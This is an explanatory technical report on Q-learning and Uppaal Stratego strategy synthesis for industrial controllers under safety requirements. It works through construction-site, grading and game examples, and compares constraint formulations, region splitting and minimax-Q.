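# Q-learning of control strategies under safety requirements

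## The task: a controller that is cheap and safe

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program finds good decisions by trying them out and recording their costs. Christopher Watkins proposed it in his 1989 Cambridge thesis, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that its estimates converge to the correct values under stated conditions. Engineers use it to build controllers, the programs that decide what a machine does next, such as when a pump runs or which of two vehicles drives first. The learner needs trial runs and a number for the cost of each step. From these it fills in a table that estimates the total cost still to come for every available action in every situation. The finished controller picks the action with the lowest estimate for its current situation.

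That table records only cost. Most machines also have to meet a safety requirement, a condition that must hold throughout a run, and the lowest-cost way to operate a machine often violates that requirement.

*Safety-Aware Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous System of Systems with UPPAAL* (Ali, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) models a construction site where a digger heaps material into a pile, a loader moves it to a transporter, and the transporter drives it to a dump. One safety rule forbids the digger and the loader to work at the pile at the same time, since they could collide. In a version simplified for this report, a vehicle must make 100 visits to a pile that it shares with another machine. At each visit it can wait for the other machine to leave, which takes 2 time units and carries no risk, or enter at once, which takes 1 time unit and carries a 2% risk of collision. A collision ends the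 mission. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### States, actions and strategies

A state describes everything about the system that affects what can happen next. For the pile, there is one state for each number of visits still to make, plus one for "collided". An action is a choice open to the controller in a state, here waiting or entering. Each step has a cost, here the time it takes. A strategy, called a "policy" in reinforcement-learning papers, is a rule that gives the controller's action in each state. A run is the alternating sequence of states and actions from the start of the mission to its end.

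If the next state is random, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, a cost for each step, and a set of goal states at which costs stop accumulating. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A vehicle whose brakes wear out over the day violates this condition unless the modeller includes brake wear in the state.

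Chance can make the cost differ between runs of the same strategy. The expected cost of a strategy is the average cost of all its possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues look for the strategy with the lowest expected cost from the initial state. Their strategies may also randomise, for instance by entering with probability 0.3 and waiting with probability 0.7. *Uppaal Stratego* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) also allows a strategy to give a set of permitted actions in each state. This is useful for safety work because something else, such as a learning algorithm, can then choose among the permitted actions.

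### Chance, opponents and clocks

The other machine at the pile may have its own controller or a human driver, so its behaviour need not be random, and how often it turns up may be unknown. A stochastic game covers such cases. It is an MDP with at least one more player whose choices also affect the next state and the cost. If the modeller leaves out chance, the model becomes a plain two-player game between the controller and its environment, which is everything the controller does not decide.

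In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) illustrate the conversion from an MDP to a game with a delivery drone that flies over a grid of city blocks. When the drone flies north from one cell in the MDP, it reaches the next cell with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind pushes it diagonally into a building. The game version removes *p* and lets an opponent choose the outcome. Because the opponent can always choose the crash, flying north from that cell is a losing move, even if such gusts are rare.

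Grid cells and visit counts represent little about time, and timing is most of the problem on a building site. A timed automaton represents time by adding one or more clocks to a diagram of locations joined by edges. A guard is a condition that must hold before the system can take an edge, and an invariant is a condition that limits how long the system may stay in a location.

David and colleagues explain their tool with several people who share one newspaper. Only one person can read a given section at a time, and each person wants the sections in a different order. The automaton for one reader has a waiting location and a reading location for each section. Take the sport section:

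- The edge from "waiting for sport" to "reading sport" has a guard, a yes-or-no variable that records whether the section is free. It is a controllable edge, drawn solid: the controller decides when this reader gets the section.
- The edge out of "reading sport" is uncontrollable, drawn dashed. The environment decides when the reader finishes, at some moment between 10 and 11 minutes after starting.
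- A stopwatch runs only in the waiting locations. Its total is the cost.

Nobody knows in advance exactly when a section will come free, so the controller needs a strategy that reacts rather than a fixed timetable. The automaton also describes the construction site, with a pile in place of the newspaper and a digger and a loader in place of the readers.

A single such diagram supports two views of the environment. If the reading time is uniformly distributed between 10 and 11 minutes, the environment is random, and the modeller can ask about average waiting time. If the modeller ignores the distribution and keeps only the interval, the environment is an adversary that may choose any moment within it. David and colleagues built Uppaal Stratego, a strategy synthesis tool that is now part of Uppaal 5, around switching between these views of the same model.

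### The Q-learning update

The Q-value of an action in a state, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the estimated total future cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the best known strategy afterwards. Tabular Q-learning stores one such number for each pair. After every step of a sampled run it corrects a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) \;+\; \alpha\,\Bigl[\,c + \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\Bigr]$$

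*s* is the state in which the controller acted, *a* is the action it took, *c* is the cost of that step and *s*′ is the state that followed. The minimum over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′ is the lowest known cost of finishing from there. The bracket is a new estimate of the total cost of taking *a* in *s*, based on one sample. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. A state in which the run ends has a future cost of zero.

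Watkins and Dayan wrote the rule for rewards, with a maximum where the cost version has a minimum. They also multiplied the value of the next state by a discount factor below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A mission that is bound to end does not need the discount, and they sketch how their proof extends to that case. Jaeger and colleagues use the undiscounted cost form above.

Suppose the vehicle has three visits left and the learning rate is 0.25. The table's provisional values are 5 for entering with three visits left, 4 for waiting with two left, and 3 for entering with two left. The vehicle enters and nothing happens. The step cost 1, and the lowest value with two visits left is 3, so the new estimate is 1 + 3 = 4. The table entry for entering with three visits left becomes 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75.

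In the next simulated run, the vehicle again has three visits left and enters, but this time it collides. The step has a cost of 1, and the collision ends the run, so no further cost is added. The new estimate is therefore 1, and the table entry drops from 4.75 to 0.75 × 4.75 + 0.25 × 1, or about 3.81. The collision lowers the estimated cost of entering because a run that ends early uses less time.

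For the table to settle on the true values, Watkins and Dayan require learning rates that shrink, but not too fast. Over all the updates of an entry, the sum of the rates must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for successive updates of an entry satisfy both conditions. A fixed rate of 0.25 fails the second, and the entry would keep jumping with every crash and every lucky passage. With suitable rates, it settles at 2.94, the true expected time for entering at all three remaining visits.

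The theorem also has a more demanding condition: the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. A learner that always takes the action with the lowest current entry can get stuck. If the table starts with 10 for entering and 5 for waiting on the last visit, such a learner waits every time, corrects the 5 down towards 2, and never finds out that the 10 was wrong. It must sometimes take actions that look worse, which is called exploration. Q-learning still works with a great deal of exploration, because the minimum in its update uses the best known next action even if the vehicle takes a different one. Singh and colleagues call such algorithms off-policy and note that they can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control. The vehicle can behave quite randomly during training while the table converges on the costs of a sensible strategy.

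Exploration on a physical machine causes real collisions. Koenighofer and colleagues give this as one reason why reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee during training. Most researchers who develop controllers for industrial machines therefore train them in simulation, where crashes waste only computing time.

Q-learning is called "model-free", a term that becomes confusing when the learner trains in simulation. Watkins and Dayan meant that the learner needs no model of its environment, because the update uses observed steps and no transition probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues compare Q-learning with M-learning, which first estimates the probabilities and costs from the samples and then calculates Q-values from those estimates. The samples in their work come from a formal model that people wrote, an approach they call "in-silico" synthesis, because for many machines no one can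 collect enough real data. In a separate study of the construction site, *Formal Modeling and Strategy Synthesis for Resource Optimization in System of Systems* (Ali, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) commends Q-learning for needing no prior knowledge of the environment. However, its learner sees only runs generated by the study's own Uppaal model, which contains all the prior knowledge.

The term "model-free" describes only the update rule, not how far the result depends on a model. Suppose the simulator of the pile put the collision risk at 0.1% per entry when the true figure was 2%. The learner would still converge, and in simulation a vehicle that always enters would complete about 90% of its missions, but on the site it would complete about 13%.

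### What minimising time selects

With the correct 2% in the simulator, the strategy that takes the least expected time enters at all 100 visits. Let *V* be the expected total time of the visits after the present one. Waiting takes 2 + *V*. Entering takes 1 + 0.98*V*, because in 2% of cases the run stops and no further time accrues, and this is less than 2 + *V* for every *V* ≥ 0.

A mission that survives this strategy takes 100 time units, compared with 200 for always waiting. The probability of surviving is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The average duration, including crashed runs, is about 43 time units, but most of that apparent saving comes from missions that ended in a wreck. Stopping the clock at a collision only partly explains why the learner prefers this strategy. If the modeller let the clock run on as though nothing had happened, entering would still take 1 time unit and waiting 2,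 so the learner would make the same choice.

The fault lies in the specification rather than the learning. The engineer specified time as the cost, and no strategy has a lower expected time than always entering, so more training runs would only reinforce that strategy. The specification treats a collision as an event that ends a run, but not as something to avoid. Koenighofer and colleagues sort the remedies into three families. The engineer can add a penalty for unsafe behaviour to the cost; add a second cost function with its own limit, which makes the model a constrained MDP; or install a shield, a component that stops the controller from taking unsafe actions. Before choosing a remedy, the engineer has to define what counts as safe enough.

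### Three strengths of requirement

The requirement that the two machines are never at the pile together can be stated mathematically in at least three ways, and a strategy can satisfy one of them while violating another.

In a safety game, a controller plays against its environment and wins if no violation ever occurs. Its strategy must guarantee this whatever the environment does. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which concerns machines that work alongside people, describes a winning strategy as one under which no unsafe state is reachable for any admissible human behaviour. In the pile example, the only winning strategy is to always wait.

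**A violation probability of at most δ** means that at most a small fraction δ of runs, such as 0.01, may contain any violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a joint chance constraint, where "joint" means that it covers all the steps of a run together. A limit of 1% per visit would be far weaker, because it allows a 63% chance of at least one collision over 100 independent visits.

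**The expected number, or cost, of violations is at most δ.** The limit now applies to an average over runs, and δ may exceed 1. Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular formulations and attribute its popularity to convenience. An expected number of violations has the same mathematical form as an expected reward, so existing algorithms can handle it with little change.

In the pile example, a limit on the probability of a collision is equivalent to a limit on the expected number, because a run contains at most one collision. If a crew instead repaired the vehicle on the spot and the mission continued, always entering would produce 2 collisions per mission on average, and the probability of at least one would still be 87%. A site manager who accepted "no more than 2 expected collisions" would therefore be allowing the vehicle to always enter, which is the most reckless strategy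 available.

A low enough limit on the average number of violations also limits the probability of any violation. Wachi and colleagues prove this with Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. For violations, that sum equals the expected number, so an expected number of at most 0.01 guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to turn a probability limit into a cost that a standard algorithm can handle, and points out that the converse does not hold. If a strategy leads to 100 violations in 1% of missions and none in the rest, the violation probability is 1% but the expected number is 1.

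A limit on average damage can still let individual runs far exceed it, as a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the run. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best strategy is to go left five times and then stop, which does 5 units of damage in every run. If only the expected damage must stay at or below 5, the paper's optimal strategy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. It earns the same average reward, but one run in six does no damage and about 6% of runs do 15 units or more, at least three times the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts an expected-cost limit and states explicitly that it is not a guarantee about each individual run.

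Safety rules that are stricter than necessary can also reduce reward. *ProSh* (2025) constructs a small MDP with an expected-cost limit of 0.5, in which the best permitted strategy chooses with equal probability between a rewarding, risky action and a harmless one. A rule that blocks every risky action excludes this strategy and loses the reward from the risky action.

In an MDP with finitely many states, a safety violation has probability zero only if it can never happen, because any violation that can happen within a finite number of steps has positive probability. This no longer holds when the model has clocks. For example, a reader who finishes at a random moment between 10 and 11 minutes has probability zero of finishing at exactly 10.5, but a hostile opponent can choose that moment. A strategy that fails only when the reader finishes at 10.5 minutes is therefore safe with probability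 1 but loses the game against that opponent.

A weaker notion of safety than any of these is widely used. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks safety levels from hard constraints, through probabilistic ones, down to constraints that the design only encourages. A collision penalty in the cost function belongs on the lowest level until someone works out or measures what the resulting strategy does.

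### Which strength to ask for

The severity of a violation matters most. Besides the rule about the pile, Ali and colleagues have one against several vehicles queuing for an occupied charging station. A site can tolerate a few queues a day, and their harm roughly adds up, so limiting the expected number is reasonable. Collisions are different, because a week without any does not make up for two. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that where violations are unacceptable, a positive limit on expected cost is misaligned with the real objective of having none. However, Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter constraints usually lower performance. For the pile, the difference between the strictest and loosest constraints is 100 time units per mission.

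A strict requirement is useless if no strategy can meet it. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that shares the air with vehicles behaving so erratically that no manoeuvre rules out a collision. Sensors that occasionally fail cause the same problem. Suppose that waiting at the pile carried a 0.01% risk of collision per visit. No strategy would then win the safety game, and even the most careful one would collide in about 1% of missions, so no strategy could meet a δ below that. Over 100,000 visits, the same vehicle would almost certainly collide, which is why Koenighofer and colleagues tie probabilistic requirements to a finite horizon, such as the mission time or the life of a battery.

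The last consideration is how far the model can be trusted. A limit on the probability of a collision is reliable only if the probabilities in the model are accurate. A vehicle that enters at five of its 100 visits has a 10% chance of a collision if the risk per entry is 2%, and an 18% chance if it is 4%. Where there are too few data to estimate these probabilities, Koenighofer and colleagues recommend the game, which needs only a complete list of what the environment can do. This is a weaker assumption, but it can still fail, and they warn that a model which wrongly marks a state as harmless gives no protection against it. Always waiting for the other machine to leave is safe whatever the risk per entry, provided that the sensor is correct when it reports that the machine has left.

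## Learning the cheapest strategy from simulated runs

Watkins and Dayan's update corrects one table entry after each step. A working tool also needs rules for which runs to simulate, what order to correct the entries in, and how to keep the table finite when the state includes a clock. Jaeger and colleagues designed an algorithm for this in Uppaal Stratego, and the UPPAAL documentation still refers to their paper for how clocks are handled. The algorithm minimises expected cost, and they say that they do not address whether the strategies it learns are safe.

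### From one run to the next

Training starts with a table of zeros and a uniform strategy, which picks every action with equal probability. The algorithm then repeats four steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

1. Simulate one run from the initial state to a goal state, drawing each action from the current strategy and each next state from the model.
2. Go through the steps of that run from the last to the first. At each step, add one to a visit counter *F* for that state and action, but never let *F* exceed a fixed cap *R*.
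3. Correct the table entry with the Q-learning update, using 1/*F* as the learning rate.
4. Turn the Q-values into sampling weights for the next run, so that cheaper actions come up more often.

When the training budget is used up, random exploration stops. The final strategy takes the action with the lowest Q-value in each state and breaks ties at random.

The backward order in step 2 saves many runs. Each correction can use an entry that the algorithm has just updated, so one run can carry a cost from the last visit back to the first. If the algorithm instead corrected the vehicle's 100 visits in the order they happened, each correction would use an outdated value for the following visit, and information about the last visit would move back only one visit per run.

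The initial zeros keep the entries for earlier visits too low until the vehicle has tried both actions at the later visits. For example, if the vehicle waits at the last visit of its first run, the entry for waiting there becomes 2. The entry for entering is still 0 because the vehicle has not tried it. The update for the previous visit then uses the smaller of the two entries, 0, as its estimate for the rest of the run.

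With rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each entry would be the plain average of its samples. The cap stops the rate from falling below 1/*R*, so recent samples count for more. This helps early in training, when the estimates of later costs are still poor and worth forgetting. Jaeger and colleagues set *R* to 2 in their experiments, so every update after the first moves the entry halfway to the new sample. Such rates do not meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions, and in a model with chance the entries never converge.

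A cap this low also handles rare events badly. When *R* is 2, the latest five samples carry 97% of the weight in a table entry. At the pile, five samples in a row are collision-free 90% of the time, so the table usually holds almost no trace of the 2% risk. This does little harm while time is the only cost, since the cheapest strategy ignores collisions anyway, but it matters as soon as the modeller assigns collisions a cost.

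### An example with one clock

In *Planning using UPPAAL SMC & UPPAAL STRATEGO*, Jensen (2021) uses a story to explain the example from the 2019 paper he co-wrote. A professor needs 18 hours for grading, and a student keeps interrupting. At each interruption, the professor can either answer the student and start the grading over, or ignore the student, keep the progress so far and spend 15 hours on a complaint later.

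In the paper's version, a clock *x* runs from 0 to 10, so one unit corresponds to two of the professor's hours. A run ends at the first interruption after *x* has passed 9. Action *a* resets *x* to 0 at no cost, while action *b* leaves *x* unchanged and adds 15 to the cost. After either action, the next interruption comes at a value drawn uniformly between the current *x* and 10, and each unit of waiting adds 2 to the cost.

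Jaeger and colleagues estimated the expected cost of three strategies by simulation. Choosing between *a* and *b* at random costs about 81.73. Taking *a* up to *x* = 7 and *b* after that costs about 51.91. The strategy their algorithm learned, which they call optimal, switches at *x* = 4.8 and costs about 48.16.

The model is small enough to check this by hand. For any strategy that takes *a* up to some value *t* and *b* above it, let *V*(*x*) be the expected remaining cost at an interruption with *x* above *t*. Action *b* costs 15 immediately, then 10 − *x* for the average wait, then the expected remaining cost at the next interruption. Solving the resulting equation gives *V*(*x*) = 14 + 2(10 − *x*) + 15 ln(10 − *x*). At *x* = 9 this is 16, which is 15 for the complaint plus 1 for the average final wait.

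Action *a* leads to an average wait that costs 10. With probability *t*/10 the next interruption again falls below *t*, and the professor is back at the start. The expected cost *E* of the whole strategy therefore satisfies

$$E = 10 + \frac{t}{10}\,E + \frac{1}{10}\int_t^9 V(x)\,dx, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{100}{10-t} + (9-t) + 15\ln(10-t).$$

For *t* = 7 the formula gives 51.81, so the simulated 51.91 was slightly high. For *t* = 4.8 it gives 48.16, as reported. The minimum cost is 48.14, at exactly *t* = 5, so the learned strategy is nearly optimal. The error adds very little to the cost because the curve is flat here, and any switching point between 4 and 6 gives a cost less than 0.7 above the minimum. For the same reason, it is hard for the learner to distinguish 4.8 from 5 using simulated costs.

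### Splitting clock values into regions

Because a table cannot hold an entry for every value of *x*, the algorithm divides the values into regions and stores one Q-value for each region and action. At first each action has a single region that covers all values, so the strategy cannot yet depend on the clock.

The algorithm keeps one candidate split for each variable in each region, such as "*x* at most 5" against "*x* above 5". It records the number, mean and variance of the cost samples on each side instead of storing the samples themselves. After each new sample, it compares the two sides using two measures. One resembles a *t*-test and detects a difference between the means. The other resembles a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, and can also detect a difference in spread.

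A single comparison is unreliable because sampled costs vary widely and successive samples depend on each other, so the algorithm keeps a running score for each kind of difference. When a comparison shows one of these differences, the algorithm moves that difference's score a small fraction of the way towards 1 and the other scores towards 0. An inconclusive comparison leaves the scores unchanged. The algorithm splits the region when a score passes a threshold. In the Q-learning experiments the fraction was 0.02, so a score needs 35 identical findings in a row to climb from 0 to just above one half. After a split, each new region takes the mean of its own samples as its Q-value.

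Each action has its own set of regions because some actions need more regions than others. In the professor's problem, answering the student resets the clock, so the expected cost of answering under the best strategy is 48.14 for every value of *x*, and one region is enough. The expected cost of ignoring the student falls from 63.14 at *x* = 0 to 16 at *x* = 9, so the algorithm must split the clock values for that action several times. The learned strategy can change its choice only at the edge of a region.

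Jaeger and colleagues chose regions over a neural network partly because strategies stored in networks are hard to verify. Regions bounded by simple limits on clocks are similar to those that model checkers for timed automata already use. The algorithm does not merge regions after splitting them, and the paper lists simplifying them during training as future work.

### What the convergence theorem covers

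For any division into regions, the lowest and highest transition probabilities and costs within each region give a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable expected cost. Splitting the regions further never loosens these bounds. With the clock divided at 5 and 9, Jaeger and colleagues obtain bounds of 23.6 and 152 for the professor's problem. The true value of 48.14 lies between them, but the bounds are too far apart to be of much use.

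They prove that the two bounds converge to the optimal cost under three conditions. The number of steps in a run must have a fixed limit, known as a bounded horizon. The transition and cost functions must be continuous, so that a small change in the state never makes the probabilities or costs jump. The regions must shrink towards zero size everywhere.

The learning algorithm does not calculate these bounds because they require the exact extremes within each region. No procedure can always find those extremes for the general class of models that Uppaal can simulate. The algorithm instead uses samples and splits a region only where its statistics differ, so the regions need not shrink everywhere. The samples also come from a strategy that changes with the table. Jaeger and colleagues leave open whether learning with such splits converges. Larsen (2022), in *Synthesis of Safe and Optimal Strategies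 for Cyber-Physical Systems*, still listed the convergence of Q-learning on regions as ongoing research.

The theorem's continuity assumption is stronger than it looks. The paper treats all its test models as meeting the theorem's conditions, but in one of them a piston keeps a ball bouncing, and a hit changes the ball's speed only if the ball is above a certain height. This abrupt change at the threshold is hard to reconcile with a continuous transition function. Guards on clocks can cause similar jumps. For such models, the theorem gives a reason to expect that fine regions can represent a good strategy, but the engineer still has to measure whether a particular training run has found one.

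### Learning the probabilities first

M-learning runs the same loop but keeps different records. For each action it counts how often a step from region ν ended in region ν′, which gives an estimated probability *P̂*, and it stores the average cost *Ĉ* of those steps. It then calculates the Q-value from these estimates:

$$Q_a(\nu) = \sum_{\nu'} \hat P_a(\nu,\nu')\,\Bigl[\hat C_a(\nu,\nu') + \min_{a'} Q_{a'}(\nu')\Bigr]$$

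Suppose the vehicle has entered the pile 500 times with three visits left and collided 10 times. M-learning estimates the collision risk at 0.02. If the value for two remaining visits is already correct at 1.98, the Q-value is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (1 + 1.98), or 2.94, which is the true value. M-learning weights every sample equally, so an old collision counts as much as a recent one. Q-learning with *R* = 2 would give a collision almost no weight after five safe passages.

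However, M-learning must estimate more quantities, and re-estimate some of them whenever a region splits. Jaeger and colleagues compared both methods with the older learning algorithms of Uppaal Stratego. They trained each method 50 times with different random seeds and tested every finished strategy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the median cost for some of their models after 1,000 and 10,000 training runs.

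| Model | Q-learning | M-learning | Older algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bouncing balls | 345 → 128 | 739 → 250 | 1,043 → 9,283 |
| Floor heating, larger-numbered rooms (6–11) | 457 → 287 | 337 → 282 | 468 → 384 |
| Highway, three cars | 31 → 8 | 57 → 14 | 13 → 6 |
| Highway, four cars, overtaking | 104 → 22 | 107 → 12 | 67 → 71 |
| Home energy use | 34 → 26 | 26 → 22 | 39 → 35 |

Neither Q-learning nor M-learning is better on every model. Q-learning does best with the bouncing balls, where the cost function gives a small penalty for each hit and a large one for each ball that drops out of reach. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that M-learning has difficulty representing such complicated cost functions. M-learning needs fewer runs for floor heating and home energy, but it takes somewhat more computing time than Q-learning, and up to five times as much on the highway models.

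The paper's discussion lists the three-car highway among the models on which M-learning eventually does better, but in its figures Q-learning has the lower median at every budget from 1,000 runs upwards. In both the discussion and the figures of an earlier version by Jaeger and colleagues, Q-learning converges faster with three cars and M-learning with four.

More training did not always help either. With three balls, the median cost for Q-learning rose from 242 after 500 runs to 345 after 1,000, then fell again. Results also varied considerably between seeds. After 1,000 runs, a quarter of the Q-learning strategies had a cost of 181 or less, about half the median, so an engineer who trains only once may get a much worse strategy than the method can produce. The highway results directly concern safety, because the cost there is the time between a crash and the end of the simulation. A cost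 of 8 means that the vehicle still crashes in some test runs, even though training was meant only to reduce crashes.

### The learning query

In Uppaal, the engineer starts the learning with a one-line query. For the pile it could read:

`strategy fast = minE(used) [<=200] {visits, Vehicle.location} -> {} : <> t>=200`

`minE` minimises the expected value of the expression in round brackets, here a clock `used` that measures the time spent on the mission. `maxE` maximises a reward instead. The square brackets limit each simulated run to 200 time units. The condition after `<>` is the goal at which a run ends, and the two lists in curly brackets contain the variables that the strategy can observe. An optional `under` at the end, followed by the name of an existing strategy, such as one that guarantees safety, restricts the learning to the actions that strategy permits.

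A time bound that is too short can distort the result. A vehicle that always waits needs 200 time units. If the bound were 150, every such run would stop at 150, and slow strategies would look faster than they are.

In Jensen's 2021 slides, the goal condition could include an event such as winning a game. The UPPAAL documentation now describes the goal as deprecated and recommends a condition that becomes true at the time bound, such as `t>=200` for a clock `t` that is never reset. The modeller then has to stop `used` when the vehicle finishes or collides. Otherwise `used` would reach 200 in every run, and the learner could not distinguish between strategies.

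The first list is for discrete expressions, and the table has a separate entry for each combination of their values. The second list is for continuous expressions, whose values the learner divides into regions. Uppaal accepts any expression in either list, but the documentation advises caution with clocks and floating-point numbers in the first list. Two runs rarely produce exactly the same clock reading, so most entries would receive only one sample.

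If the query has no lists, the strategy observes the entire state. Once the engineer adds lists, the strategy observes an automaton's location only if the query names it, as `Vehicle.location` is named above, so a location is easy to leave out by accident. Without `Vehicle.location`, the strategy in the pile query could not distinguish a vehicle that is deciding whether to enter from one that has already collided.

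The model must also suit the learner. Jensen warned in 2021 that Stratego could not set the length of a delay. At each decision, the controller either acts at once or waits until something else happens, so the model needs an explicit action for "wait 2 time units". He also advised against guards on the controller's edges because they break an assumption of Q-learning. He noted that the developers were working on these restrictions.

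Few of the learning settings appear in the user documentation. UPPAAL's *Options Menu* describes the settings for search and statistical tests but lists no learning rate, cap on the visit counter or thresholds for splitting. The 2019 experiments used *R* = 2, which may not be the default today. UPPAAL's *Changelog* also records a November 2023 update to prlearn, the library that contains the learning algorithms. Anyone who wants to reproduce a learned strategy should therefore record the UPPAAL version and all command-line settings along with the query.

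### What the strategy can observe

Leaving variables out of the lists makes the table smaller and can make learning much faster, but according to the UPPAAL documentation, the strategy may not converge to an optimal one. This can happen because a missing variable merges situations that need different actions.

Suppose the 2% collision risk at the pile is an average. On one visit in five the other machine is close by and entering carries a 10% risk, while on the other visits entering is harmless. A variable `near` records which case applies. If `near` is in the list, the table has separate entries for the two cases, so a strategy can wait when the other machine is close and enter immediately otherwise. A mission then takes 120 time units on average and never ends in a collision. Without `near`, samples from both cases go into the same entry, and every visit appears to carry a 2% risk. The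 only way to avoid all collisions is then to wait on every visit, and a mission takes 200 time units.

Adding the variable makes a safe and fairly fast strategy available, but a learner that minimises only time will still enter at every visit.

A hidden variable causes a further problem if its value persists from one visit to the next. If the other machine tends to stay near the pile for an hour, recent visits help predict the next one, but the table does not take them into account. Jensen therefore tells users that the observed part of the state must itself be Markovian.

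A query can omit some variables without making the strategy unsafe. Larsen describes a farm where two robots carry loads along a shared road between a field and a silo. His query lists the locations of the robots and of the rain automaton as discrete, and two load variables and the time as continuous. It omits the number of the road segment that each robot occupies. The robots must not meet on the same segment, but a safety strategy computed beforehand already prevents that. The learned strategy averaged a reward of 969 over 1,000 time units, versus 339 for choosing randomly among the same safe actions. Larsen gives no result for a query that includes the segment numbers, so it is unknown whether omitting them lowers the reward.

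Observing too much is also a mistake, and one that is easy to make with Uppaal's default. Jensen demonstrates this with the Monty Hall problem, a game show in which a prize is hidden behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. If the query has no lists, the learned strategy observes the variable that holds the prize's position and goes to that door. Jensen's corrected query lists only the contestant's stage in the game and the door that the host has opened. A simulated construction site has similar hidden values, such as the time at which the digger will finish. A strategy that relies on them will perform well in simulation, but the real vehicle has no sensor to measure them.

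## Learning against an opponent rather than chance

The vehicle at the pile has so far faced a fixed 2% risk of collision. If a person drives the other machine, the risk can change once the driver notices that the vehicle no longer waits. Ordinary Q-learning cannot represent this change because it models the problem as an MDP. Littman (1994) points out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP treats every other agent as part of the environment, with behaviour that never changes.

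In a zero-sum stochastic game, the controller plays against an opponent that tries to maximise the controller's cost. The controller looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost against the opponent's worst response. Drivers and machines on a building site rarely behave like such an opponent, but assuming that they do gives an upper limit on the strategy's expected cost against any behaviour the model allows.

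### The value equation for players who take turns

The textbook chapter *Sequential Problems* traces stochastic games to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Each state of such a game has a value, which is the expected future cost when both players choose as well as they can. If the players take turns, only one of them acts in each state, and the values satisfy

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\min_{a}\Bigl[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr] & \text{if the controller acts in } s,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\max_{a}\Bigl[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr] & \text{if the opponent acts in } s.\end{cases}$$

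*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the pile examples. The maximum in the second line is the only difference from an MDP.

Suppose that the vehicle chooses first at each visit, and the other machine observes whether it enters before choosing whether to drive in as well. Time is still the only cost, and a collision still ends the mission. If the other machine drives in after the vehicle enters, the vehicle's remaining cost is 1. If it stays away, the remaining cost is 1 plus the value of the later visits. The opponent maximises the cost, so it has no reason to cause a collision. The value of the mission is therefore 100, and the controller's best strategy is to enter every time. Against a real driver who goes in at the wrong moment, this strategy could cause a crash on the first visit. The opponent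 maximises only the cost the engineer specified, so the worst case covers collisions only if they add to that cost.

Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, learns the values from sampled runs. For players who take turns, its update is

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,c+\gamma\,W(s')\,\bigr]$$

where *W*(*s*′) is the lowest Q-value in *s*′ if the controller acts there and the highest if the opponent does. The table also has entries for the opponent's actions, and in simulation the learner chooses the moves of both players.

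Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, note that minimax-Q converges to the value of the game if costs are discounted or the game is certain to stop. As with ordinary Q-learning, the learner must keep trying every action, including the opponent's. This exploration matters more against an opponent than against chance. If the table starts with zeros, the learner soon tries the controller's untried actions because they have low estimated costs. But the same low estimates make the opponent's untried actions look harmless, so without random exploration the learner may never find out how much damage they do.

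### Simultaneous moves

Two machines that approach a pile from opposite sides may have to decide at the same moment. The controller's cost then depends on a pair of actions. Take a single visit with these costs:

| | Other machine comes | Other machine stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle enters** | 10 | 1 |
| **Vehicle waits** | 2 | 3 |

Waiting has a cost of 2 if the other machine comes, does its work and leaves. The cost is 3 if the other machine stays away, because the vehicle then waits longer before going in.

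If an ordinary Q-learner trains with a machine that comes on 5% of visits, its average penalty is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 for entering and 2.95 for waiting, so it learns to enter every time. That policy incurs a penalty of 10 per visit if the other machine later starts coming every time. Always waiting keeps the penalty to at most 3 per visit.

The vehicle can do slightly better than 3 by randomising. If it enters with probability *p*, its expected cost is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p* when the other machine comes, and *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* when it stays away. The first expression rises with *p* and the second falls, so the worst-case expected cost is lowest where they are equal, at *p* = 0.1. The expected cost is then 2.8 whatever the other machine does. The other machine can guarantee an expected cost of at least 2.8 by coming with probability 0.2, so 2.8 is the value of the game.

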